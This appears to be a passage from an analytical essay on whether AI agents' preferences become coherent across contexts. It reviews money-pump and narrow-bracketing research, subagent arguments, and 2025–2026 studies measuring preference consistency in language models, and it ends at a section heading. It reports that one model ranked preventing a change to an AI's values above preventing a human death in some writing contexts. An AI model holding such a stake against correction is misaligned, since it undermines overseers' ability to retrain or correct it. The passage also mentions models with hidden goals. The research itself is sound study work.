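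In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that such inconsistencies harm people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, but none showed anyone being continually exploited in this way. Of 1,036 articles on other mismatches, such as between choosing and pricing, only four tested for harm.

In those four studies, people mostly learned quickly. In one, 33% of responses showed the mismatch at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, the mismatch disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of 54 participants. In a third, trading reduced the average cost of each mismatch by 39% but did not make mismatches less frequent. When other researchers used real money but no trader exploited the participants, mismatches did not decline over six rounds.

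These results suggest that pressure towards agreement can be strong when a trader works in both contexts and the victim sees the loss. They don't suggest that the pressure is common, although Arkes and colleagues point out that a lack of evidence for harm isn't evidence that there is none. The participants only had to change how they priced lottery tickets, not what they wanted in life.

### Narrow bracketing

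The best formal support for pressure on preferences to agree across contexts comes from research on narrow bracketing, which means making each choice without considering how it combines with others. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people two choices at once. In a version with dollar amounts, the first choice is between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second is between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

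Many people take the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. The table compares this combination with the opposite one.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain of $240, with a 75% chance of losing $1,000 | Gains $240 | Loses $760 |
| 25% chance of gaining $1,000, with a sure loss of $750 | Gains $250 | Loses $750 |

The opposite combination has the same probabilities and is $10 better in each case. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, whatever they think about risk.

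Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in a London laboratory and in a survey of the American public. The laboratory used pounds instead of dollars, and the small stakes were a hundredth of the amounts above. The next table gives the share of people who chose the worse combination.

| Experiment | Stakes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Small, real | 60% |
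| Tversky and Kahneman | Large, hypothetical | 73% |
| Laboratory | Small, real | 28% |
| Laboratory | Small, hypothetical | 34% |
| Laboratory | Large, hypothetical | 54% |
| Survey | Large, hypothetical | 66% |
| Laboratory, combined outcomes shown | Small, real | 0% |
| Survey, combined outcomes shown | Large, hypothetical | 6% |

In the last two rows, the researchers added up the outcomes and let people choose directly among the four combinations. Almost nobody then picked the worse one, so the mistake came mainly from treating the choices separately. With another pair of choices, however, 29% of people still chose the worse combination when they could see the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

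Their theorem shows that the problem is much more general than these examples. It uses the risk premium of a gamble, which is its average payoff minus the sure amount that a person considers equally good. A 25% chance of $1,000 is worth $250 on average, so someone who prefers a sure $240 has a risk premium of at least $10. Subtracting $1,000 from each payoff gives the gamble in the second choice, which loses $750 on average. Someone who prefers that gamble to a sure loss of $750 has a risk premium of zero or less. The second premium is therefore at least $10 lower than the first, and the person gives up $10 by making both choices.

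Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that whenever adding a fixed amount to every payoff changes a narrow bracketer's risk premium, there is a pair of independent choices in which that person picks a dominated combination. The only way to be safe is to have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the premium never changes. Among preferences that maximize expected utility, the standard risk-averse form is

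u(x) = −e^(−rx)

where x is the gain or loss and r, a positive number, measures dislike of risk. Adding c to every payoff multiplies every utility by e^(−rc), so the person ranks gambles exactly as before. Simply valuing each dollar equally is also safe. Most people's choices don't fit either pattern. From the survey, Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that one pair of choices could cost the typical person about $183.

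Combining only some choices can still reduce the risk of exploitation. In *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, Ke and Zhang (2026) study people who group their sources of income and consider risks together within each group but not between groups. They show that merging groups makes it easier to avoid dominated choices. An assistant that considered all its bookings together, but separately from its repairs, would be partly protected.

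### What the theorem assumes

Rabin and Weizsäcker's narrow bracketers have the same preferences in both choices and care about the total amount of money they end up with, but they mistakenly ignore that total when they choose. The theorem therefore explains why an agent that already cares about a total across contexts should consider its choices together. It doesn't explain why an agent would care about such a total.

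Suppose the assistant makes the two choices for different customers. Anna wants the sure $240, and Ben would rather risk losing $1,000 than lose $750 for certain. The assistant gives each what they want. Their combined prospects are $10 worse than they could have been, but neither Anna nor Ben has made a mistake. The $10 matters only to someone who adds up both accounts, such as an operator who pays for both.

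Even an agent that cares about the total can avoid the loss without considering its choices together. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) shows that narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices if a person's preferences are additive and don't depend on context. An agent that valued every dollar equally on every job would have such preferences, so it could decide each job separately and get the same result.

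Constant absolute risk aversion gives little protection here, because it works only when the risks are independent. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $49 to a 50% chance of $100. Somebody offers it a choice between $49 and a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, then a choice between $49 and a bet that pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. It takes $49 both times and ends up with $98, although the two bets together would have paid $100 for certain. The risks in an assistant's jobs may well be linked too, since a rise in the price of computing time would affect both trips and repairs.

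Rabin and Weizsäcker did not study how often dominated combinations arise in everyday life, but they note that one bad pair among many decisions makes the whole set worse than it could have been. They also found little sign that more able people choose dominated combinations less often. Survey participants who answered three maths questions correctly chose them slightly less often, and those with a bachelor's degree slightly more often, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is a reason not to assume that a capable reasoner will consider its choices together unprompted, although people vary far less in ability than AI systems might.

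### Context as part of what is valued

A defender of context-bound goals can reply that the context is part of what the agent values. Arkes and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest is offered a fruit basket with one apple left and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, he would have taken one. His preference seems to reverse, but taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

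Similarly, we could treat storage during a booking and storage during a repair as different goods. The assistant would then have traded 4 units of one good for 1 unit of another, so it wouldn't have ended up with less of the same good.

The same defence could excuse the fruit trader, who could claim that an apple received for a pear is different from an apple received for a quince, so its preferences don't form a cycle. If any difference between outcomes can count, transitivity rules out nothing. The philosopher John Broome made this objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991), as *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) recounts. Broome concluded that there must be limits beyond consistency on what a rational agent can prefer.

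*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything that matters to the agent, so it can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. On this view, the theory can require the assistant to be consistent about the goods it distinguishes, but can't determine which goods it should distinguish.

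For predicting AI systems, the philosophical dispute matters less than who bears the loss. The polite guest would do the same again even if somebody pointed out the pattern, because he cares about manners. The assistant might also stand by its trades, but its operator now has 1 unit of storage instead of 4. Calling Monday's storage a different good makes the assistant coherent but doesn't return the missing units to the operator. If the operator retrains or replaces assistants that waste supplies, there is still pressure toward preferences that agree across contexts.

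Some differences in exchange rates are not wasteful. For example, an assistant may need computing time before a booking deadline on Monday but have little use for it on Tuesday. If unused time expires overnight, Monday's computing time and Tuesday's are different goods, and even an agent with a single goal would value them differently.

### One price, separate goals

An agent can also avoid the loss by using one exchange rate for shared resources while keeping its final goals separate. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares about saving lives and not at all about money. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, and a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves 1. If ten departments each need a machine and Robert buys the transplant instead, he saves 1 life with money that could have saved 30. If he saves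 as many lives as he can, his choices will fit a single price per life, apart from options too large for his remaining budget. He doesn't need to want money for this to hold, because any money he spends on one treatment is unavailable for others.

Robert has one final goal, but the same reasoning applies when two goals share resources. Suppose the assistant's operator gives each job some storage and some computing time. On trips, an extra unit of computing time is worth 2 units of storage, and on repairs, an extra unit of storage is worth 2 units of computing time. Moving 1 unit of storage from trips to repairs and 1 unit of computing time from repairs to trips makes both jobs go better. Such swaps keep helping until a unit of computing time is worth the same amount of storage in both jobs, and the assistant can make them without deciding how many repaired programs a trip to Vienna is worth.

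Yudkowsky might reply that the assistant has decided this implicitly. In one version of his example, Robert values children's lives more than old people's. Either Robert's spending fits some consistent relative value for the two groups, or he could reallocate the money to save more people in one group without losing any in the other. Similarly, an observer could often calculate the relative value the assistant places on trips and programs from how it uses its supplies.

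But that number could reflect the operator's decisions rather than the assistant's goals. If the operator doubled the supplies for repairs, the number would change even though the assistant's goals stayed the same. Yudkowsky stresses that the argument doesn't show there is any such number in Robert's head. The pressure to avoid waste can therefore produce agreement between the two jobs about how much storage is worth without producing a goal that covers both.

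### Committees and contracts

A group of agents can avoid money pumps without having a single utility function. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines a committee of two choosing pizza. One member always wants pepperoni, the other always wants mushroom, and both must agree to any change, so they keep whichever pizza they have when somebody offers the other. No utility function over toppings describes this behaviour, but nobody can take money from the committee by trading in circles. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that don't go in a circle, as long as the number of possible outcomes is finite. He calls its members subagents, meaning agents that together make up a larger one.

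Suppose the assistant has two subagents, one that cares about trips and one that cares about repairs. On Monday, the travel subagent has no objection to trading 4 units of storage for 2 units of computing time. The repair subagent values that computing time at only 1 unit of storage, so it blocks the trade and the assistant keeps its storage.

However, this works only because the repair subagent has a vote while the assistant is booking a trip. If each subagent were active only during its own job, both trades would go through as before. The committee protects its shared supplies by letting each goal influence both contexts, so neither goal is fully context-bound. The assistant still has no single final goal, but its motives are less separate than those shard theory describes. Separate accounts would avoid this, because the repair subagent would not need a veto if the travel subagent could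 spend only its own storage.

Wentworth's main example of a group without a utility function is a financial market. How a market trades depends on how wealth is divided among its traders, which depends on what happened before. So a market can return to the same prices and then behave differently, even though nobody can easily exploit it.

He later changed his mind after Soares argued that the subagents would make deals. *Why Not Subagents?* gives another pizza example. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. They receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can refuse. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't trade mushroom for pepperoni through anchovy, because John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni.

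Before the offers begin, they could agree that each will sometimes give up his veto. They can set the probabilities so that they get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before. Both are then better off on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if the pair make all such deals, they will act like a single agent with a single utility function.

This is probably the best argument that separate goals would merge under pressure, but it requires more than a wish to avoid losses. John and David must care about future offers when they make the deal, have similar expectations about them, and keep their promises. An agent with a per-task goal that ends on Monday night has no reason to give up anything on Monday for a better result on Tuesday. Merging would also only improve the average result, whereas Petersen's rule already protects an agent with incomplete preferences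 from any sure loss. If the deal did happen, the assistant's utility function would still be about trips and programs, with a fixed way of weighing them and no new aim behind them.

### Where the pressure would come from

Developers often train AI systems in episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task and ends with a score. If each episode begins with fresh supplies, a bad trade on Monday can't lower Tuesday's score, so training doesn't make the exchange rates more alike. It may even make them differ more, since the assistant scores best on trips by trading away storage it doesn't need, and best on repairs by doing the reverse.

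Wentworth and Lorell suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to improve its score, might settle an agent's preferences before the agent starts trading. This could happen only if the score depended on the combined result of the trades. For example, developers might train the assistant on simulated months in which it books trips and repairs programs, paying for both from one account. The score would then fall whenever the assistant bought computing time at a high price and sold it at a low one.

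Deployment is more likely to meet the conditions for a loss. An operator may give the assistant one budget for all its work and a memory that lasts between jobs, and a supplier that sells to it every day might notice what it will pay. But the operator sees the bill and has easier remedies than giving the assistant a new goal. The operator could set a fixed price for each resource, give each job its own account, forbid resale, or have another program add up the effects of pending purchases before the assistant approves them. Rabin and Weizsäcker did something similar to the last of these when they showed people the combined outcomes of their choices, which eliminated the dominated choices in their laboratory.

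Competition between companies might favour assistants that waste less. Wentworth observes in *Why Subagents?* that such selection is usually unaffected by whether a system's preferences depend on its past. A company comparing assistants by monthly cost would have no reason to prefer one with a single goal over an equally cheap one with separate goals and a price list.

Finally, the assistant might notice the problem itself by reading its records on Tuesday and seeing that Monday's booking had used up the storage it now needs. If it cares only about today's repair, it has no reason to prevent this from happening again next week. It would have a reason to propose a deal or a fixed exchange rate if it wanted programs to work whenever they come up, but then it would already have a goal that outlasts the task. A user could also ask it to review the month's use of storage. It might work out that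 it had given up 4 units of storage for 1 and recommend a single exchange rate, without caring whether anyone followed the advice.

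## Whether preference consistency in language models rises with capability

If the arguments about money pumps and exploitation are right, more capable systems should have more consistent preferences. Since 2025, researchers have tested this prediction on language models, mostly by asking models to choose between described outcomes. Results differ, partly because the studies measured different kinds of consistency.

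### Asking a model to choose

Forced-choice elicitation measures a model's preferences by making it pick one of two described outcomes many times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that describes two states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" (A) and "You receive a horse" (B), and tells the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. A single reply is weak evidence of a preference, because a model may answer differently next time or favour whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues therefore usually gave the model each prompt ten times, swapped the order of the options, and combined the replies into a percentage.

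They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a mean utility plus some random noise, as if the outcome's value varied a little from one try to the next. The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where μ is an outcome's mean utility, σ is the standard deviation of its noise, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

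Suppose the kayak has a mean of 0.8 and noise of 0.6, and the horse has a mean of 0.2 and noise of 0.8. The difference in means is 0.6, and the combined noise is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Since Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, the language model should choose the kayak about 73% of the time. Halving the noise of both outcomes would raise this to about 88%.

The researchers estimate these numbers from answers about many pairs. In a Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time, so no set of means can fit preferences that go in a circle, like the fruit trader's. A good fit, especially on pairs the researchers left out of the estimate, is therefore evidence of a consistent ranking.

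### 500 outcomes and 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, ranging from small gifts to a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. These form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers tested only some, concentrating on those that seemed hard to rank. They compared 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, using each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a measure of capability.

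More capable models chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. These models also had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. If a model tossed a coin for each pair, the probability would be 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

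Transitivity is only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the researchers also tested preferences over lotteries. They compared the utility a model gave to a lottery with the average utility of its possible outcomes, and found that the two were closer in more capable models. This also held when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election result.

The researchers checked whether the rankings depended on superficial features of the prompt. They reworded the questions, translated them into seven languages, introduced typing errors, changed the labels on the options, and put the questions inside long records of software repairs. The utilities from different versions of the prompt correlated strongly, but most of these checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A strong correlation across hundreds of outcomes can also hide changes in how a model ranks two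 outcomes of similar value.

Option order had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often chose A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities predict other choices better. But a preferential gap would also produce a 50–50 split. To rule that out, the researchers would need Thornley's test of slightly improving one option.

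### Ladders of improving outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made improvements of this kind in *Incoherent Values?*, though for a different purpose. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test, because it doesn't show whether a model's values extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

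Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing a single property. Each outcome and its six versions formed a "ladder" of seven statements, which could run from a poor generator to an excellent one. Human reviewers picked 35 ladders for revision, then another model, GPT-5.5, checked all 146, and the researchers kept 100.

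They compared all seven steps of each ladder with the same 30 statements from outside it, 20 times per pair. Each combination of a ladder and an outside statement produced a curve of seven win rates, so each model had 3,000 curves. A curve is monotonic if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, a curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% is monotonic, but it would not be if the fifth were 48%.

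Six models were tested both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). The table shows the share of their curves that passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
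| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't come with capability, and that earlier researchers overstated how coherent models' values are.

Unclear ladders can't explain most of the failures, because models picked the higher of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time. But when each step was compared with a statement from outside the ladder, the models didn't always choose the higher step more often than the lower one.

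The ladders aren't perfect. In one check, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Just 9 of the 146 ladders were clearly clean at every step, and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept inconclusive ladders that passed the other checks because they saw no strong evidence against them.

### How strict the ladder test is

One small dip among seven win rates is enough to fail a curve. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, the average pass rate of 59.5% would correspond to a dip at only about 8% of steps, with the win rate rising or staying level at the rest. The dip rate would be about 20% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning and under 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

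Ajayi and colleagues' measures of the overall trend are consistent with this. They fitted each set of win rates with a curve that never changed direction, and these curves explained 93% of the variation on average. A steady fall would score as well as a steady rise on this measure, but a second test counted only rises and found a statistically significant one in 77% of curves. In a third test, they used a statement's position on its ladder to help predict choices they had held back. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the predictions ranked the two correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 66% after the researchers shuffled the positions.

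The dips probably aren't just random variation between answers. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, so repeating a question would usually have given the same answer. Most win rates were close to 0% or 100%. A fall from 100% to 50% could mean the model chose the ladder statement in both orders at one step and in only one order at the next. Some failures may therefore come from the order effect that Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference.

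The test is lenient in one respect, because a completely flat curve passes. If the outside statement describes a catastrophe, a model can sensibly choose every version of the generator over it, but that doesn't show how the model responds to small improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves on average. With reasoning, it had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the lowest share of significant rises, 58%. Reasoning also raised the pass rates of all three GPT-5.4 models while lowering their shares of significant rises. Some of the improvement in pass rates may therefore come from models making firmer choices that no step of the ladder changes. Counting the flat curves separately would show how much.

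Ajayi and colleagues suggest that a coherent model should pass nearly 100% of the time. They didn't test people, so we don't know whether a person would come close. They found the lowest pass rates in personal freedom and religion, and suggest that models may have learned people's disagreements about these subjects from their training data. That is plausible, but only three ladders covered personal freedom and one covered religion.

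### Why both results can be true

Transitivity concerns which of two outcomes usually wins, while monotonicity also depends on how often it wins. Suppose a model prefers an excellent generator to a good one, but chooses the good generator over a kayak 90% of the time and the excellent generator over the kayak only 80% of the time. This violates monotonicity, because the preferred generator beats the kayak less often. The preferences are still transitive, because both generators usually beat the kayak. They would form a cycle only if the excellent generator's win rate against the kayak fell below 50%.

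A language model can fit the Thurstonian model perfectly and still fail a ladder. Suppose the kayak now has a mean of 0 and noise of 0.5, the good generator a mean of 1.0 and noise of 0.5, and the excellent generator a mean of 1.2 and noise of 1.0. The formula gives the good generator a win rate of about 92% against the kayak, and the excellent one about 86%. The excellent generator wins less often, despite its higher mean, because its utility is noisier. But this can't explain many of the failures Ajayi and colleagues found, because the excellent generator in this example would beat the good one only 57% of the time, far below the 97% they observed between steps of the same ladder.

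The choice of outcomes probably matters more. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 will often differ greatly in value, so a model that confuses outcomes of similar value can still rank an asteroid strike below a kayak and a kayak below a fall in global poverty, and produce very few cycles. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value by design, so the same confusion shows up much more often. Mazeika and colleagues' result suggests that large models have a fairly stable overall ranking, though Ajayi and colleagues' result suggests that it is unreliable in its details.

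### The consistency of errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something else that they also call incoherence. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose four models estimate a train fare that is really €100.

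| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always €110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| €100 or €120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| €90 or €110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| €99 or €101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last model is by far the most accurate, and its answers differ by only €2, yet it gets the highest possible score for incoherence. A model can therefore become more incoherent in this sense while making fewer and smaller mistakes.

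Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, though not every model did every task. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

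As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster, so error-incoherence rose.

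None of this measures the consistency of preferences. Calculating bias requires a right answer, and the question about the kayak and the horse has none. A model might always try to please its user but be unreliable at arithmetic, so its goal would be stable but its errors would vary widely. A model with a hidden goal might answer every question correctly, leaving no errors to analyse.

Soon after publication, RobertM (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that Hägele and colleagues switch between their technical definition of "incoherence" and its ordinary meaning, and that the experiments wouldn't justify conclusions about future alignment problems whatever their results. A commenter on the post wondered how models could be getting less coherent while METR was finding that they could do ever longer tasks. Both could be true, as the table suggests, because the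 share of error due to variance can rise while total error falls.

Others criticized the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible explanation unrelated to the particular models tested also fits the results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts that errors vary more as reasoning gets longer, but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

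A critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so that variance makes up more than 99.9% of its error, and asked whether this should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that simple definitions and measurements of how errors change with scale will predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments. The first claim seems right, but the example is reassuring because the bias is tiny. A model with a million times as much of both kinds of error would have the same error-incoherence and would not be reassuring.

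### Judgments on a user's behalf

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models contradict themselves when they estimate what a user would pay. Suppose the travel assistant says that its user would pay up to $300 for one flight and $260 for another. The second flight would then have to be $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. But if someone asks the assistant directly how much cheaper it would have to be, it may say $70, which is inconsistent with the values it gave.

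The researchers gave six models written descriptions of users' preferences and asked each question about flights, apartments and hotels 15 times. They then found the dollar values that best fitted all the answers. Every model failed the test of overall consistency. Depending on the model, the remaining error averaged 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of cases, the ranking of two offers clearly reversed when a model compared them directly instead of valuing them separately.

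These results matter for anyone who lets an assistant shop for them, but they provide little evidence about whether models' own preferences become more consistent with capability. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, and Ford and colleagues did not test the effect of scale. They also didn't test people, who often contradict themselves about prices too. Comparing the six models is also difficult. Qwen 3.6 had the largest error on hotels but the fewest statistically significant contradictions, possibly because its answers varied so much that contradictions were harder to detect.

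### Scale, reasoning time and type of test

Mazeika and colleagues' evidence that consistency rises with scale comes from a wide range of models, all from 2024 or earlier. Some were so small that they may have had trouble understanding the questions. Ajayi and colleagues mostly tested newer models, and their clearest comparison involves just three sizes of GPT-5.4. They note that developers often make small models by distillation, training them on the outputs of larger ones, and suggest that this might make preferences more coherent. Distillation would also make the effect of size hard to isolate. Consistency may rise steeply until a model understands the questions well and then depend more on how developers train it. Neither study tests this idea directly, but it fits the finding that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed 60.0% of its ladder curves without reasoning, well above standard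 GPT-5.4's 41.3%.

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it, and by at least 17 percentage points in each GPT-5.4 model. It lowered the rate for GLM-4.5 Hybrid by almost 9 points. The researchers also changed the prompt when they turned reasoning on, and limited the GPT-5.4 models to 150 or 200 tokens of output, compared with 3,000 for the others, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from reasoning itself. Hägele and colleagues found that longer attempts were less consistent, but they mainly compared long and short attempts under the same settings. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Allowing more reasoning may therefore make answers more consistent, even though an unusually long attempt at a particular question is a sign that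 the model is struggling.

The type of test affects the result at least as much as the model does. A model that always answers "A" would get perfect scores for monotonicity and error-coherence without having any preferences. Ajayi and colleagues swap the options, so its win rate would be 50% at every step, and its flat curves would count as monotonic. On a multiple-choice exam with the options in a fixed order, all its errors would be bias, so its error-incoherence would be zero. It would score poorly on other measures, because it would never be decisive in Mazeika and colleagues' sense and would pick the higher step of a ladder only half the time.

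A claim that a model's preferences are coherent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test the model passed. The evidence that consistency rises with capability is strongest for broad rankings of very different outcomes, and weak for small improvements to a single outcome. Even a model that did well on both kinds of test would only have shown that it ranks outcomes consistently when asked. It might rank them differently during a task such as booking a trip, or ignore the ranking when it acts.

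## Whether measured preferences hold across contexts and guide action

A model's ranking of outcomes would be better evidence of a cross-context goal if the ranking stayed much the same while the model did different jobs, and if the model worked harder for outcomes near the top than for those near the bottom. Researchers tested both conditions in 2026.

### The same choices in five settings

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) required five models to pick one of two options, either for a writing task (a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script) or with no task mentioned. For the writing tasks, one line before the options named the task, and a line after them told the model to reason within it. The models could write up to 768 tokens before each answer and made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

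In the first study, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. Each model's answers on each trait were compared across ten pairs of contexts, giving 60 comparisons per model. Between 15 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 33 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of these showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 3. Rewording the questions mattered much less. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, rewording in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%.

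The second study used a shortened version of Mazeika and colleagues' list, with 50 outcomes such as deaths averted, sums of money and an AI system avoiding shutdown. The correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, so the overall order changed little, but 60.8% of individual outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed more. To calculate these rates, Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For example, if a saved life has a utility of 2.0 in a news article and $1 million has a utility of 1.0, the life is worth twice as much. If the utilities in a Reddit post are 3.0 and 0.6, the life is worth five times as much, and the exchange rate has risen 2.5-fold. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest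 rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The average shift between two contexts was about 1.55-fold.

Some of these changes affect choices that matter for safety. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death when the death was in any of six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three contexts. If protecting its values were a final goal with a fixed weight, the type of document should have made no difference.

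### Changed values or a different audience

The models may have chosen what suited each kind of document, just as a speechwriter can praise low taxes in one speech and public spending in the next without changing her mind. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a model's preferences change or only its prediction of what users expect.

Context affected answers even on the two more factual traits, where values are hardly at stake. A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on who is reading about it, so a model can change its answer without any change in its values. On these traits, 31% of comparisons showed a significant difference, compared with 40% on matters of taste. The changes were smaller, though, with the gap in average rank between richer and poorer parts of the world moving by 0.4 places on the factual traits and 1.9 on matters of taste. Some of the change on matters of taste may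 therefore also have happened without a change in values.

To test whether a model's choices shift between contexts because its audience changes, researchers could ask it in each context to predict what its readers would choose, and then to make a choice that no reader would see. If its predictions differed across contexts but its private choices agreed, the audience would explain most of the shift.

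The shifts don't rule out a cross-context goal. A model with the constant goal of pleasing its readers would choose differently for different readers, just as Bostrom's pi calculator behaves differently when its circumstances change. But the shifts make it unlikely that the fitted utilities, with their precise exchange rates, describe such a goal. The stable broad ranking isn't strong evidence for a cross-context goal either, because almost all training data presents nuclear war as worse than a small debt.

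### Whether five models show a trend

Trhlik and colleagues say that sensitivity to context appears to increase with capability. The table separates the country comparisons about taste from those about fact, and adds three measures from the study of outcomes.

| Model | Taste (of 40) | Fact (of 20) | Significant rank changes | Average change in rank | Exchange-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
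| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 5 | 12.0% | 2.7 places | 1.69× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 5 | 17.4% | 1.5 places | 2.15× |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 29.4% | 3.0 places | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14 | 6 | 17.6% | 2.9 places | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 14 | 33.0% | 2.6 places | 3.68× |

Claude's lead in the country study comes entirely from the factual traits. On matters of taste, Qwen had one more significant difference than Claude. In the study of outcomes, Claude had significant rank changes nearly three times as often as the smallest Llama, but its outcomes moved about as far on average. This is probably because Claude's answers vary less between tries, which makes a change of the same size easier to detect.

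The exchange-rate shifts grow from the smallest Llama to Claude, so there may be a real trend. But the five models come from four developers and differ in design and training as well as capability. The two Llama models are the closest to a fair comparison, and the larger one had more significant changes, though its outcomes moved less. Testing several sizes of model from the same family, trained in the same way, would be more informative than adding another unrelated model.

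Even if the trend is real, it is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more consistent preferences. A capable model might rank outcomes consistently within each context and also be better at noticing which context it is in.

### Working for a preferred outcome

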